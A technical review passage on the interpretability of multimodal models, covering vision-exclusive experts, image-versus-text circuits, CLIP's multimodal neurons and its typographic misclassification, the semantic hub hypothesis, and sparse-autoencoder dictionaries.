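Ge and colleagues found that the vision-exclusive experts process objects as well as background and produce outputs of normal size, which rules out two simple explanations for the harmless lesions. In Qwen3-VL, patches containing the object that a question asked about went to these experts at 2.7 times the rate expected under even routing, compared with 2.3 times for background patches. Patches with more detail were also more likely to go to them. Their outputs were on average 0.175 times the size of their inputs, close to the 0.164 average for all experts.

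The researchers also used ASCII art, pictures made of ordinary characters, to test whether these experts process shapes in any format. When the models received ASCII art as text, they sent it to the vision-exclusive experts at 0.8 to 1.2 times the even rate, far more often than they sent captions. But shuffling the characters in each line destroyed the pictures and barely changed the routing, so the experts were apparently responding to long runs of characters that don't form words.

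This control is limited because Qwen3-VL could barely recognise ASCII art. It chose the right description out of four 31.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. If the model rarely recognises the picture, its routing could hardly depend on what the picture shows. The experiment shows that these experts can become active without a recognisable shape, but not whether they would respond to shapes the model could recognise.

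### Load balancing as a cause

Ge and colleagues argue that load balancing creates most vision-exclusive experts. For example, if a batch has 1,800 image tokens and 100 text tokens, and each token goes to 8 of 128 experts, the router makes 15,200 selections in each layer. Perfect balance would give each expert about 119. Text accounts for only 800 selections, enough to fill fewer than seven experts. Most experts can therefore reach 119 only by receiving many image tokens, and experts that receive no text are the easiest to fill this way.

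However, balancing the load doesn't require exclusive experts, because the load would also be balanced if image and text tokens both spread evenly over all 128 experts. Load balancing produces exclusive experts only if the router also treats the two kinds of token differently, for example by sending text to a limited group. The division therefore depends on a real difference between the modalities, which load balancing can then enlarge.

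Kimi-VL's balancing mechanism remains active after training, so its effect can be tested directly. The model adds a learned number, or bias, to each expert's score before choosing the highest-scoring experts. When Ge and colleagues set all these biases to zero, the number of vision-exclusive experts fell from 144 to 53. The eight experts in each layer that received the most image tokens handled 54% of image selections, up from 27%. No vision test score changed by more than 5 points, which is within the tests' noise.

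Most of Kimi-VL's exclusive experts are therefore exclusive because of the bias. The remaining 53 might have developed their preference even without load balancing, or they might have acquired it because the bias was active throughout training. Turning the bias off after training cannot distinguish these possibilities. A model trained without any balancing would be a cleaner comparison, but such models tend to send everything to one expert, as the LIMoE experiments showed.

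The argument also doesn't reliably predict which modality gets more experts. *SMoES* (2026) agrees that ordinary load balancing tends to give most experts to image tokens, which are numerous but each carry little information. Yet Gemma 4 26B has 521 experts that receive almost only text and 292 that receive almost only images, when both modalities have equal weight. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), which trained models from scratch, likewise found more text experts than image experts despite a balancing loss, so the number of tokens cannot be the only influence.

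*Long-Tailed Distribution-Aware Router For Mixture-of-Experts in Large Vision-Language Model* (2025) proposes a design that could help settle this. The design applies load balancing to text tokens but not to image tokens, so that rare and informative parts of a picture can go to specialised experts. If balancing image tokens creates vision-exclusive experts, models with this design should have fewer of them than otherwise identical models with ordinary load balancing.

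### Training on text alone

Ge and colleagues also tested what happens to the vision-exclusive experts when a model stops receiving images. They based the experiment on research on blindness, which found that other senses can take over parts of the brain that normally process vision. They trained Qwen3-VL for another 1,200 steps on written conversations and varied how strongly training encouraged balanced use of the experts. If the unused experts could help process text, the model should gradually send more text to them.

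At the start, 2.7% of text selections went to the vision-exclusive experts, compared with 11.8% under an even spread. Without load balancing, the share rose only to 3.1%. With the penalty Qwen3-VL's developers had used, it reached 3.6% or 4.5%, depending on the penalty's strength. The rise was the same when the researchers froze the experts' weights, so it came from changes in the router. Only a bias like Kimi-VL's moved a lot of text into these experts, which received 11.3% of text selections at one setting.

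Forcing text into these experts did not improve the model's predictions of text, which became slightly worse while the bias was active. It did not clearly harm vision either. After 400 further steps on captioned images, nearly all versions scored within two questions of a model that had skipped the text-only phase on each of four 40-question tests. This fits the lesion results, because if vision did not depend on those experts, sending text to them was unlikely to displace it.

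However, the training was short, at about 20 million tokens, and the researchers adjusted the experts only through small added matrices. With longer training, more of the experts might come to process text. The experiment also began with a model that had already learned to process images, so it cannot show whether the same experts would have specialised in something else if the model had never seen images.

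### Choosing experts for further training

Marsili and colleagues reach a more positive conclusion about expert specialisation. They found that experts also differ by subject, such as medicine or mathematics. Their method, ExpertLens, uses these differences to choose which experts to train when adapting a model to a new field. It does not identify vision-exclusive experts, so the two studies test different groups of experts.

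ExpertLens uses the model's weights to select experts for a given subject, without example images or questions. Each expert has a vector of router weights, w, and receives a token when the token's vector aligns well enough with w. The method multiplies w by the matrix that the model normally uses to turn its final vectors into words, which gives a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The ten highest-scoring entries suggest what kind of token the expert receives. A language model then judges which of the ten relate to the subject, and ExpertLens selects the expert if at least nine do.

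In Qwen3-VL, this method selected 2,768 experts for mathematics, 1,103 for medicine and 1,290 for remote sensing (satellite and aerial images). Images from each field tended to reach the matching experts. But the labels are noisy, because the judging model sometimes counted fragments such as "ly" and "ness" as medical. The mathematics group also contains 45% of the model's experts, so many of them can hardly be narrow specialists.

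The researchers then trained the model on the three fields one after another, updating only the selected experts and some shared parts. The table shows accuracy in each field right after training on that field. LoRA is a common method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

| What the researchers trained | Mathematics | Medicine | Remote sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
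| The whole model | 63.8% | 53.6% | 51.6% |
| Experts selected by ExpertLens | 64.6% | 53.7% | 51.9% |
| The same number of random experts | 60.8% | 52.0% | 51.3% |
| LoRA | 55.8% | 52.0% | 49.4% |

ExpertLens matched full training while updating 21.7% to 47.0% of the parameters, and training was four times as fast on average. It also did better than random selection, though by less than a point in remote sensing.

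A second control makes the mathematics result harder to interpret. When Marsili and colleagues chose random experts only from those that ExpertLens had rejected, the model did as well on mathematics as with the selected experts, and better than with random experts from the whole pool, many of which ExpertLens had labelled mathematical. If the experts labelled mathematical mattered more for mathematics than the others, leaving them all out should have made the result worse. Leaving out the selected experts did make results worse in medicine and remote sensing, so the labels seem more useful there.

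Performance also depended heavily on the shared parts. In a separate comparison, training only the selected experts gave 52.2% on mathematics. Training the router as well, which let the model learn new ways of sending tokens to those experts, raised this to 63.4%.

These findings are compatible with the lesion results, because an expert can be a good place to store new knowledge if the relevant tokens already reach it, even if the model could do without what it currently computes. Ge and colleagues recommend that developers choose experts by lesion instead of by routing, but they did not test this for further training. Their evidence is stronger for making models smaller. They removed the 727 vision-exclusive experts in Qwen3-VL together with the 727 least-used ones, almost a quarter of the total, and no vision test score fell by more than 5 points. Removing an equally large random set lowered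 one test score by 11.6 points.

### Does redundancy rule out a module?

A module, as defined here, does an identifiable job and depends little on other parts. If disabling a part of the network does no harm, the part is dispensable, but it could still be a module. Similarly, an aircraft with two navigation systems can fly safely when one fails, but each is still a navigation system.

Ge and colleagues similarly describe the vision-exclusive experts as an example of degeneracy, a term from biology for different structures that can perform the same function. That description fits Gemma 4 26B. Silencing all its experts at image positions lowers its score by 25.5 points, so together they do something important, but removing only the vision-exclusive ones has little effect. The remaining experts must therefore be able to perform the same function.

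In Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL, accuracy on most vision tests barely changes even when no routed expert processes the image tokens. The work these experts do on image tokens therefore seems mostly unnecessary for these tests, apart from reading. Calling the experts a redundant image module implies that they do something useful that another part of the model could also do, but the only evidence that they do anything useful is their activity.

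Researchers could test the idea by silencing every expert at image positions, then restoring only the vision-exclusive ones and comparing the result with restoring an equal number of random experts. If the exclusive experts recovered much more of Gemma 4 26B's lost accuracy, that would show they can do a specific job, even though the model has other ways to do it. If random experts recovered just as much, there would be little reason to call the exclusive ones a module. The test would be less useful in Qwen3-VL, where only reading accuracy falls far enough for a recovery to be clear.

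A negative result would apply only to whole experts. Image processing could still be separate in particular attention heads, or along directions in the activity that many experts share. But a negative result would matter for proposals like Ngo's module pruning, which depend on finding the right parts to delete. In that case, someone who used routing counts to remove Qwen3-VL's vision would delete 727 experts, and the model could still process images.

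## The same task given as an image and as text

An expert contains many neurons, so a model could use every expert for both images and text but still use different neurons or attention heads for each. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) looked for this finer division. They gave three vision-language models the same tasks as images and as text, found the circuit responsible for each version, and measured how many components the two circuits shared.

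### Five tasks in two forms

Each prompt consists of data, a question and a final token position where the model produces a one-word answer. Apart from small differences in wording, only the data changes between the image and text versions. In the counting task, the data is a list of seven objects, such as books, cups and trees, or a picture of such objects, and the model has to count the objects of one kind. In the arithmetic task, the data is a calculation, written as text or shown as a picture of the same characters. In the ordering task, the model has to name the colour of an object in a row of four. In the factual recall task, the data is the name or photograph of a person or landmark, and the model has to answer a question such as which sport the athlete plays. In the sentiment task, it has to say whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral.

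The table shows each model's accuracy on the text version, followed by its accuracy on the image version.

| Model | Counting | Arithmetic | Ordering | Factual recall | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 79.3% / 70.9% | 99.2% / 67.6% | 86.8% / 74.2% | 73.5% / 68.1% | 97.4% / 92.6% |
| Pixtral 12B | 49.3% / 66.1% | 25.7% / 22.7% | 77.4% / 80.6% | 83.4% / 45.0% | 98.3% / 69.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 89.3% / 73.4% | 99.0% / 87.5% | 76.1% / 46.0% | 80.7% / 66.5% | 98.7% / 92.6% |

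Accuracy is 12.7 points higher on average with text than with images, though Pixtral does better with images on counting and ordering. The two versions are not always equally hard. When a question is about a photograph of an athlete, the model first has to recognise the person, whereas the text version gives the name.

All three models have a separate image encoder. The circuits describe what happens after it, in the layers that images and text share.

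### How the researchers found the circuits

In this study, a component is an attention head or a single feed-forward neuron at a particular token position, so the same head at two positions counts as two components. To score components, the researchers paired each prompt with another from the same task with a different answer. Ideally, they would have patched one component at a time with its activation from the other prompt and measured the change in the logit difference (LD), the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the other prompt's answer.

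The models have far too many components for that, so the researchers estimated all the effects together:

score(u) = |(a′ᵤ − aᵤ) × average of ∂LD/∂aᵤ|

Here aᵤ and a′ᵤ are the activations of component u on the original prompt and the other prompt. The derivative is the change in LD per unit change in activation, averaged over five blends of the two inputs. If an activation goes from 2 to 5 and each unit changes LD by 0.4 on average, the component scores 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. The researchers averaged each component's scores over many prompts and ranked the components.

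They then tested circuits of increasing size, each made up of the highest-scoring components. For each size, they ran the model on new prompts and gave every component outside the circuit its activation from the other prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is

F = (LD_circuit − LD_none) / (LD_full − LD_none)

where LD_full comes from the intact model and LD_none from a run in which every component has the other prompt's activation. Suppose LD is 6 in the intact model, −4 with everything replaced, and 4.5 with only the circuit left alone. Its faithfulness is then 8.5/10, or 85%. For each task and modality, the researchers chose the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%.

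These circuits contained between 1% and 20% of the model's components. The researchers tried circuit sizes at every whole percentage from 1% to 100%, and two sizes below 1%. In 14 of the 15 pairs, the image circuit was larger than the text circuit, partly because images take up more token positions.

A circuit that passes a faithfulness test is enough for the task, but the model may not need it. If a model has two sets of neurons that can each count objects, either set could pass. Researchers would need to lesion one set to show that the model depends on it.

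### Overlap corrected for chance

The simplest measure of overlap between two circuits is intersection over union (IoU), the number of components they share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. For example, if two circuits have 100 components each and share 25, they contain 175 different components in total, so their IoU is 25/175, or about 0.143.

Some of this overlap would occur by chance. Two random circuits of that size would share about 10 components, for an IoU of 10/190, or 0.053. Nikankin and colleagues correct for this with

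corrected overlap = (IoU − IoU_random) / (1 − IoU_random)

which gives (0.143 − 0.053)/(1 − 0.053), or about 0.095. A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means that the circuits are identical. Because neurons far outnumber attention heads, the researchers computed overlap separately for each and averaged the results.

The corrected overlap averaged 18%. It was near zero at the data positions, 12% at the question and 38% at the answer. At the data positions, the researchers compared only which heads and neurons the circuits used, because an image patch has no matching word in a text.

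These percentages make the circuits look more separate than they are. In the example, each circuit shares a quarter of its components with the other, but the corrected score is below 10%. Circuits of that size would share about 28 components out of 100 at a score of 12%, and about 58 at a score of 38%. The two circuits may therefore share more than half their components at the answer position.

Unequal circuit sizes lower the score further. If the text circuit has 100 components at the question and the image circuit has 400, their IoU cannot exceed 0.25, even if the image circuit contains the entire text circuit. The correction for chance doesn't remove this limit. The paper gives sizes only for whole circuits, so it is unclear how much this affected the scores at the question and answer.

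Position matters too. At the question, a head that does its work one token later in the image version counts as a different component.

A useful comparison would measure the overlap between circuits for two written versions of the same task, such as a list of objects and a sentence that mentions them. If that overlap were also only 12% at the question, the separation would have little to do with images. Nikankin and colleagues cite earlier studies that found high overlap between circuits for similar tasks in text-only models, which suggests that modality does matter. But those studies did not use the same tasks, models and scoring, so they can't replace the missing comparison.

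### Exchanging parts between circuits

Two circuits that share few components might still do the same thing. To test this, the researchers swapped one part at a time between the circuits. For example, they replaced the question part of the text circuit with that of the image circuit and measured the faithfulness of the combination on text prompts. They also did the reverse on image prompts and averaged the two results.

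The exchange changes only which components keep their normal activations while the rest receive activations from the other prompt. It does not move any weights or activations between the circuits. A successful exchange means that the components the model relies on at the question's token positions in one modality are also enough in the other. The researchers scaled the results so that 0 is the faithfulness with random components in place of the exchanged part, and 1 is the faithfulness of the original circuit.

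Swapping the question or answer parts had little effect on faithfulness, but swapping the data parts reduced it to the level of random components. This happened even though the researchers left the swapped components active at every data position.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the question and answer parts do the same job in both modalities with different components, while the data parts do different jobs. If so, separate components don't always have separate functions. Comparing only the lists of components would suggest that the model has an image module and a text module for counting, when it may have two interchangeable ways of handling the question. Deleting the components that one modality relies on might then leave the ability intact, as removing the vision-exclusive experts did in Qwen3-VL.

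The exchanged parts may instead work well because of the components that the circuits share at the question and answer. An exchange always keeps these components, while random replacements would usually leave them out. If the shared components are the most important ones, an exchange could work well even if the others did nothing similar. This explanation is more plausible at the answer, where the circuits overlap more. Researchers could test it by exchanging only the components that the circuits don't share.

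How much the question positions matter also varies between tasks. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used activation patching to trace how image information reaches the answer. When a model had to recognise an object, the information went directly from the image tokens to the last token, and patching the text tokens had no effect at any layer. For questions about spatial relations, the information passed through the text tokens first. When the task was to locate an object, the route depended on the dataset. The image circuit for a task may therefore differ from one set of pictures to another.

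### Counting beyond the training range

A skill learned in one modality may not work in the other, even when a model's parts are interchangeable. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (Pang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, with a two-layer image encoder and a two-layer language part, to count up to 99 characters in text but only up to 49 black stones in pictures of Go boards. The model then counted 50 to 99 characters perfectly, but never gave the right number for boards with 50 to 99 stones.

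A linear probe on the encoder's output still recovered the exact number of stones, so the encoder had not lost that information. The model could also judge whether a board and a list of characters matched in number, with more than 70% accuracy over most of that range, where guessing would give 50%. It had the information about quantity and had learned the number words, but could not connect the two for quantities that were never paired with their words in training.

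Pang and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of attention heads that the model needed for each kind of counting. In 73.58% of 6,400 cases, the sets for images and text shared no heads. They take this as evidence that the model represents numbers separately for each modality, but they do not compare it with chance. If each set contained two heads out of 24, for example, two random sets would share no heads 84% of the time. They also removed heads in a fixed order, and if several heads can do the same job, the order affects which ones remain.

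The failure to count more than 49 stones is better evidence of a functional separation than the lack of shared heads. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, also counted characters much better than stones. It became unreliable above about five stones, although a probe could still recover the number. The researchers did not compare attention heads in that model.

This result is compatible with the successful exchanges because the counting task of Nikankin and colleagues used only seven objects, a quantity that models often see in both images and text. Two circuits can be interchangeable on familiar examples even if the model can't apply what it learned in one modality to unfamiliar examples in the other.

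### Models with different training histories

The three models allow a limited comparison of training methods. Gemma-3's language layers were trained on images from the start, while Qwen2-VL's began with the weights of a text-only model. Pixtral's language part also came from a text model, Mistral NeMo. *Pixtral 12B* (2024) reports that its image encoder was trained from scratch.

The circuits overlapped little in all three models, including Gemma-3, which was not made by adding images to a finished text model. Adding images late is therefore not the only cause of separate circuits.

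The data are not enough to determine whether early exposure to images makes circuits more or less separate, because Gemma-3 12B and Qwen2-VL 7B differ in other ways that could also affect the circuits. Gemma-3 12B is larger. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), it trained on 12 trillion tokens, learned to imitate another model's predictions, and used a frozen image encoder. *Qwen2-VL* (2024) describes 1.4 trillion tokens of training on top of the original text model, during which the developers also adjusted the encoder.

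A study of factual recall suggests that the amount of image training may matter as much as when it begins. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models for facts about things in pictures and compared the answers with answers to the same questions in text. They used only pictures whose subject the model had identified correctly. For models adapted from a text model, the text answers came from that original model.

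| Model | Language layers began as | Accuracy with text | Accuracy with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | A text model | 30% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B | A text model | 41% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | A text model | 30% | 28% |
| Gemma-3 12B | A multimodal model | 40% | 40% |

Gemma-3 12B lost no points, but Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the successor to Qwen2-VL, lost only two even though it started from a text model. *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes about 4.1 trillion tokens of multimodal training, 2.6 trillion of which were used to train the language layers.

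Venhoff and colleagues also estimated which layers mattered for these answers. The original text models used early layers at the tokens that named the subject, and later layers at the last token. Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5-VL used the same two groups of layers for pictures, while the LLaVA models used only the later group. Two circuits can use the same layers but different neurons within them, so this is consistent with the low overlap between circuits.

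*The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) also compares models trained from scratch on several modalities with models adapted from text models. It studies how image information reaches the text, and describes this route as localised in the models trained from scratch. To isolate the effect of training order on circuits, researchers would have to train two models with the same design, data and number of steps, and change only when the images are introduced.

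### Moving image representations to earlier layers

Because the circuits differed most at the data positions, Nikankin and colleagues looked there for the cause of the accuracy gap. At each layer, they compared every image token with the tokens of the matching text and recorded the highest cosine similarity. The average of these values rose with depth, but in most models the image tokens came to resemble the text only in later layers. By then, much of the image information had already passed to the question tokens.

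The researchers tried to correct this with back-patching. They ran the model once and stored the image tokens' activations from later layers. They then ran it again with the same prompt and replaced the activations in earlier layers with the stored ones, so the rest of the model could use the more text-like versions sooner. For each model and task, they tried many combinations of layers and kept the best one. For Qwen2-VL on the ordering task, the best combination moved activations from layer 18 to layer 15. For Gemma-3 on the counting task, it moved them from around layer 36 to around layer 5.

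Back-patching raised accuracy on images by 4.6 points on average and closed about 32% of the gap between image and text. Pixtral improved by 17.8 points on sentiment, but no model gained more than 2.4 points on factual recall. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.2% in Qwen2-VL, from 62.2% to 66.2% in Pixtral and from 65.7% to 70.3% in Gemma-3.

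The method needs no further training, but it runs much of the model twice. The reported gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the layers that gave the best accuracy and do not describe testing that choice on a separate set of questions.

Back-patching also passes the image through some layers twice, and the extra computation might explain the improvement. As a control, the researchers did the same with the text prompts, and accuracy rose less than with images in about 79% of cases. But accuracy on text was often already too high to rise much. Qwen2-VL, for example, answered 99.2% of the written arithmetic questions correctly without back-patching, which could therefore have added at most 0.8 points. Repeating the procedure on the image tokens several times nearly always lowered accuracy, which does show that more computation is not helpful in itself.

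Venhoff and colleagues found a weaker effect when they tested back-patching on three LLaVA models. They gave each model 100 questions that it had answered wrongly but the original text model had answered correctly. Back-patching corrected 13% of the answers. Copying feed-forward outputs from the text model into early layers at well-chosen positions corrected 35%, but copying them to random positions still corrected 16%. Because the models had started with no correct answers, any disturbance could only improve the score, and some of the 13% may be due to chance. The test covered only factual recall, where Nikankin and colleagues also found small gains, and it used fixed layers instead of searching for the best ones.

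Back-patching helps, but the reason is less certain. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, report that image tokens change very little from layer to layer in PaliGemma, a smaller vision-language model. When they put image activations from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17, the output stayed almost the same. If later image representations are nearly identical to earlier ones, moving them back to earlier layers should make little difference.

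But small changes from one layer to the next can add up over many layers. The last layers may also no longer need the image tokens, as Ogata and Nakashima found in Gemma 4 12B. Replacing the tokens there would then have no effect, even if they had changed a lot. Shanbhag and colleagues saw a larger effect when they put the same early activations into the middle layers, which suggests that the image tokens change in ways that matter while the model is still using them.

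## Neurons and features that respond to one concept in both images and text

The circuits for the image and text versions of a task overlapped most at the answer, so a model may process the two separately at first and combine them later. Dorrell and colleagues' theory also predicts mixing for facts expressed in both pictures and captions. The earliest evidence of such mixing came from single neurons in CLIP, long before most of the work on separation.

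### The Spider-Man neuron

CLIP has one network for images and another for captions, connected only at the end, where the model compares their output vectors. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the image network of a mid-sized version of CLIP. One of its neurons responded to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comic-book drawings of him, and to a picture of the word "spider". By contrast, a neuron that detects people in Inception v1, an older image classifier, responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

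The researchers found these neurons by looking up the images that activated each neuron most. They also used feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts an image step by step until it activates the neuron as strongly as possible, and they turned English words into pictures to see which words affected the neurons. They judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons to be interpretable. Another 18% responded to several unrelated but recognisable things, and the researchers could not interpret the remaining 6%.

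The images that activate a neuron most strongly can give a misleading impression of what it responds to, so Goh and colleagues studied a few neurons across their full range of activation. For one that responded to Donald Trump, they collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and sorted them by hand. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. The neuron responded more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence.

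CLIP's image network never receives text tokens. When the Spider-Man neuron responds to the word "spider", it responds to pixels in the shape of letters, so it combines several forms of a concept within one modality. Text affects the neuron only through training, when the image network learns to produce vectors that match captions. Photographs, drawings and film posters can have the same name in their captions, so a neuron that responds to all three helps with the matching. An earlier version of CLIP, which learned to predict text instead of matching it to images, had similar neurons, so the matching objective does not seem essential.

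It is less certain whether captions are essential. Inception v1 was trained without captions, but it also differs from CLIP in other ways, and Goh and colleagues acknowledge that older models may contain similar neurons that nobody has found.

### Misclassification caused by written labels

A network that treats a written word and the object it names as evidence for the same concept can mistake a labeled object for the thing named on the label. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes a demonstration in which CLIP classified an apple as an iPod because someone had attached a handwritten note reading "iPod" to it.

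To test such labels, Goh and colleagues wrote a short text in eight places on each of 1,000 photographs and counted how often the model's top prediction changed to the target class.

| Text added | Intended class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | 36.4% |

The text changed only 7% to 8% of the pixels. The researchers found "shark" by trying class names, but they found the other three by looking for neurons that seemed sensitive to particular text. For example, one neuron responded to piggy banks and also to "price", "cheap" and dollar signs. Knowing what a neuron responds to therefore let them predict a mistake, which is a practical form of understanding. They did not disable the neurons to check whether the mistakes depended on them.

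Many concepts have no neuron of their own. CLIP represents most of the people it recognises through a combination of neurons. OpenAI reports that the model can often tell when a photograph shows San Francisco, but its researchers could not find a "San Francisco" neuron or a simple combination such as "California" and "city". They suspect that this information lies along a direction in the model's activity or in some more complicated structure.

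### The semantic hub hypothesis

CLIP's two networks share no layers, so its neurons cannot show how a single network handles several modalities. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, studied models whose shared layers process every input. They propose that the middle layers of such a model give similar vectors to inputs with similar meanings, whatever their language or modality, rather than reserving a separate subspace for each language or modality. The name comes from a theory of the brain in which areas for sight, hearing and other senses (the spokes) pass information to a common hub in the anterior temporal lobe.

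Their main test compares an image's vector h with the vectors of its own caption and of another caption:

sim(h(image), h(own caption)) > sim(h(image), h(other caption))

Here sim is cosine similarity. For 1,000 photographs, this held on average in two vision-language models, LLaVA and Chameleon. It also held in the intermediate layers of SALMONN, an audio-language model, for 1,000 sounds and their labels. Text-only models gave the same result for 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, with the largest difference in the middle layers. Unlike CLIP, none of these models was explicitly trained to make the representations of matching inputs similar.

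A network can pass this test while keeping its modalities mostly apart. Suppose a vector has four entries, for "this is an image", "this is text", "dog" and "cat". A photograph of a dog is (3, 0, 1, 0), its caption is (0, 3, 1, 0), and a caption about a cat is (0, 3, 0, 1). The photograph's cosine similarity is 0.1 to its own caption and 0 to the other, so the network passes the test, even though 90% of each vector's squared length comes from the entry that identifies the modality. The test can detect a shared component but cannot show that it is the main one. Ogata and Nakashima also found only partial overlap between the image and text subspaces in Gemma 4 12B.

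A second test uses the logit lens, which scores the model's vocabulary by applying its output matrix O to the vector h from an earlier layer,

p = softmax(Oh)

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities. When Llama-3, a mostly English model, read Chinese text, its vectors from layer 17 to layer 31 were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word itself. In Baichuan-2, a mostly Chinese model, the pattern was reversed. The shared space therefore seems to take on the language that dominates training.

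Wu and colleagues gave LLaVA plain red, green, blue and black pictures. In the best layers, the vocabulary entry closest to an image patch was the right colour word slightly more than 20% of the time. That is far above chance, since the vocabulary has thousands of entries, but low for such simple images.

### Replacing a picture with a word

Similar vectors do not show that a model uses the similarity, so Wu and colleagues also changed the vectors directly. They gave Chameleon a picture with two colours and asked which colours it showed. From a chosen layer onwards, they replaced the vectors of all patches of one colour with the output vector of a different colour word, minus that of the original colour word. At the best layer, the model named the new colour and the untouched one in more than 80% of 48 cases. The untouched colour served as a control, because an intervention that only made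 the model more likely to say the new word could have disrupted both answers.

In a similar experiment, they played animal sounds to SALMONN and asked whether the animal was a mammal. Subtracting the vector for the correct animal's name and adding the vector for another animal's name changed the probability of "yes" in the intended direction. The added vector was for a name, so the model still had to work out from it whether the animal was a mammal.

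These experiments show that the later layers can use a word's vector at a position where they normally receive part of a picture or a sound. The experiments are weaker evidence about what happens without intervention, especially in Chameleon, where the researchers overwrote the patches in every remaining layer. A model might respond to word vectors at image positions even if its own image vectors are usually quite different from them.

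LLaVA's language layers came from a text model, so it may have learned to use images by fitting them into a space that language had already shaped. Chameleon is better evidence that a hub can form without starting from a text model, because its developers trained it on mixed images and text from the start.

A network can process each kind of input separately in its early layers, as Gemma 4 12B does, and still have a hub in its middle layers. In the brain theory, too, separate processing comes before the hub.

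### Why dictionaries split by modality

Concepts without their own neurons may still have their own directions. Researchers look for these directions with sparse autoencoders, which approximate a vector x as Wz. The columns of W form a dictionary of feature directions, and z gives the strength of each feature, with nearly all entries at zero. In *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) trained dictionaries of 8,192 features on CLIP's 512-number output vectors and allowed only 32 features to be active at a time.

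A picture and its caption often activate few of the same features, even though CLIP learns to give them similar vectors. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that standard sparse autoencoders assign different features to images and text, and Lee and colleagues trace the finding to *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025). Kaushik and colleagues call a dictionary modality-split if none of its features respond to both images and text.

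Such a dictionary does not necessarily mean that the model represents the two modalities separately. Kaushik and colleagues argue that the sparse autoencoder is partly responsible for the split, because ordinary training optimizes it only to reproduce each vector accurately, not to use the same feature for a picture and its caption. They prove that if paired vectors are similar enough and a split dictionary reproduces them with K features each, another dictionary can reproduce them with K + 1 features each and give every pair at least one shared feature.

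The theorem shows that a shared dictionary can exist, but the shared entries need not be general concepts such as "dog". The new dictionary may also need an extra entry for every pair. For 10,000 pairs, that would be 10,000 extra entries, more than the researchers' whole dictionaries contained.

Their experiments are more informative. They added a group-sparse penalty to training,

L = Σᵢ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²)

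where zᵢ and wᵢ are the strengths of feature i for a picture and its caption. If each activates one feature with a strength of 1, the penalty is 2 when the features differ and about 1.41 when they are the same. They also switched off the same random set of features for both members of a pair during training, so that both had to choose from what was left.

These changes produced many more features that responded to both images and text. The researchers tested the features by classifying pictures, comparing each picture's active features with those of the class names. On CIFAR-10, a test with ten classes, accuracy rose from 65.7% with an ordinary dictionary to 84.2%, compared with 91.6% for CLIP's original vectors. On ImageNet it rose from 30.3% to 37.3%, still far below CLIP's 68.6%. The method also worked for music and text. The ordinary dictionary's 65.7% accuracy shows that it was only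 partly split between images and text, since a complete split would make every comparison zero.

### One concept with two directions

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, dispute the assumption behind a shared dictionary, that a concept has the same direction in images and text. They trained one sparse autoencoder on image vectors and another on text vectors, then looked for features that tended to be active for the same image–caption pairs. In CLIP, the activations of an image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but the features' directions were about 55 degrees apart (cosine similarity 0.58). In four models, most of the strongly correlated pairs also had clearly different directions.

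With enough entries, a dictionary can reproduce both directions exactly by storing them separately. If a penalty forces them to share an entry, the best single direction lies halfway between them and loses a fraction (1 − ρ)/2 of each feature's mean squared strength, where ρ is the cosine similarity. For baseball, that loss is 21%. A dictionary with too few entries also merges directions, but it merges those that lie close together, which may belong to different concepts.

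Whether a concept splits into two features therefore depends on both the model and the tool. If the two directions were identical, an ordinary dictionary could use one entry for both without loss. Because they differ, the dictionary's size and the training penalty determine whether it learns two features or one. The measured distances may also include error from the tool, since two autoencoders trained separately could find slightly different directions even for the same data. Training two autoencoders on images alone and comparing their matching features would show how large this error is.

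Lee and colleagues propose keeping separate dictionaries for images and text and matching their features afterwards. An algorithm pairs each image feature with one text feature to maximize the total correlation across training pairs. The table compares methods with the same total number of parameters.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Right caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
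| One dictionary | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| One dictionary with the group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Two dictionaries, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Two dictionaries, matched | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

The last two rows use the same features and differ only in how the features are numbered, yet accuracy on ImageNet rises from 0.1% to 25.1%. Modalities can therefore correspond closely even when they share no features, so the number of features that respond to only one modality is weak evidence of how separate the concepts are.

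*From Flat to Hierarchical* describes another way to find shared features. Its method selects a vector's features one at a time, and each new feature accounts for part of what the earlier ones did not. A picture of a zebra and the text "a zebra in the savannah" may first activate different features for their modalities, and then the same feature for "zebra". This would make sense if CLIP's vectors combined a part that depends on the modality with a part that depends on the concept.

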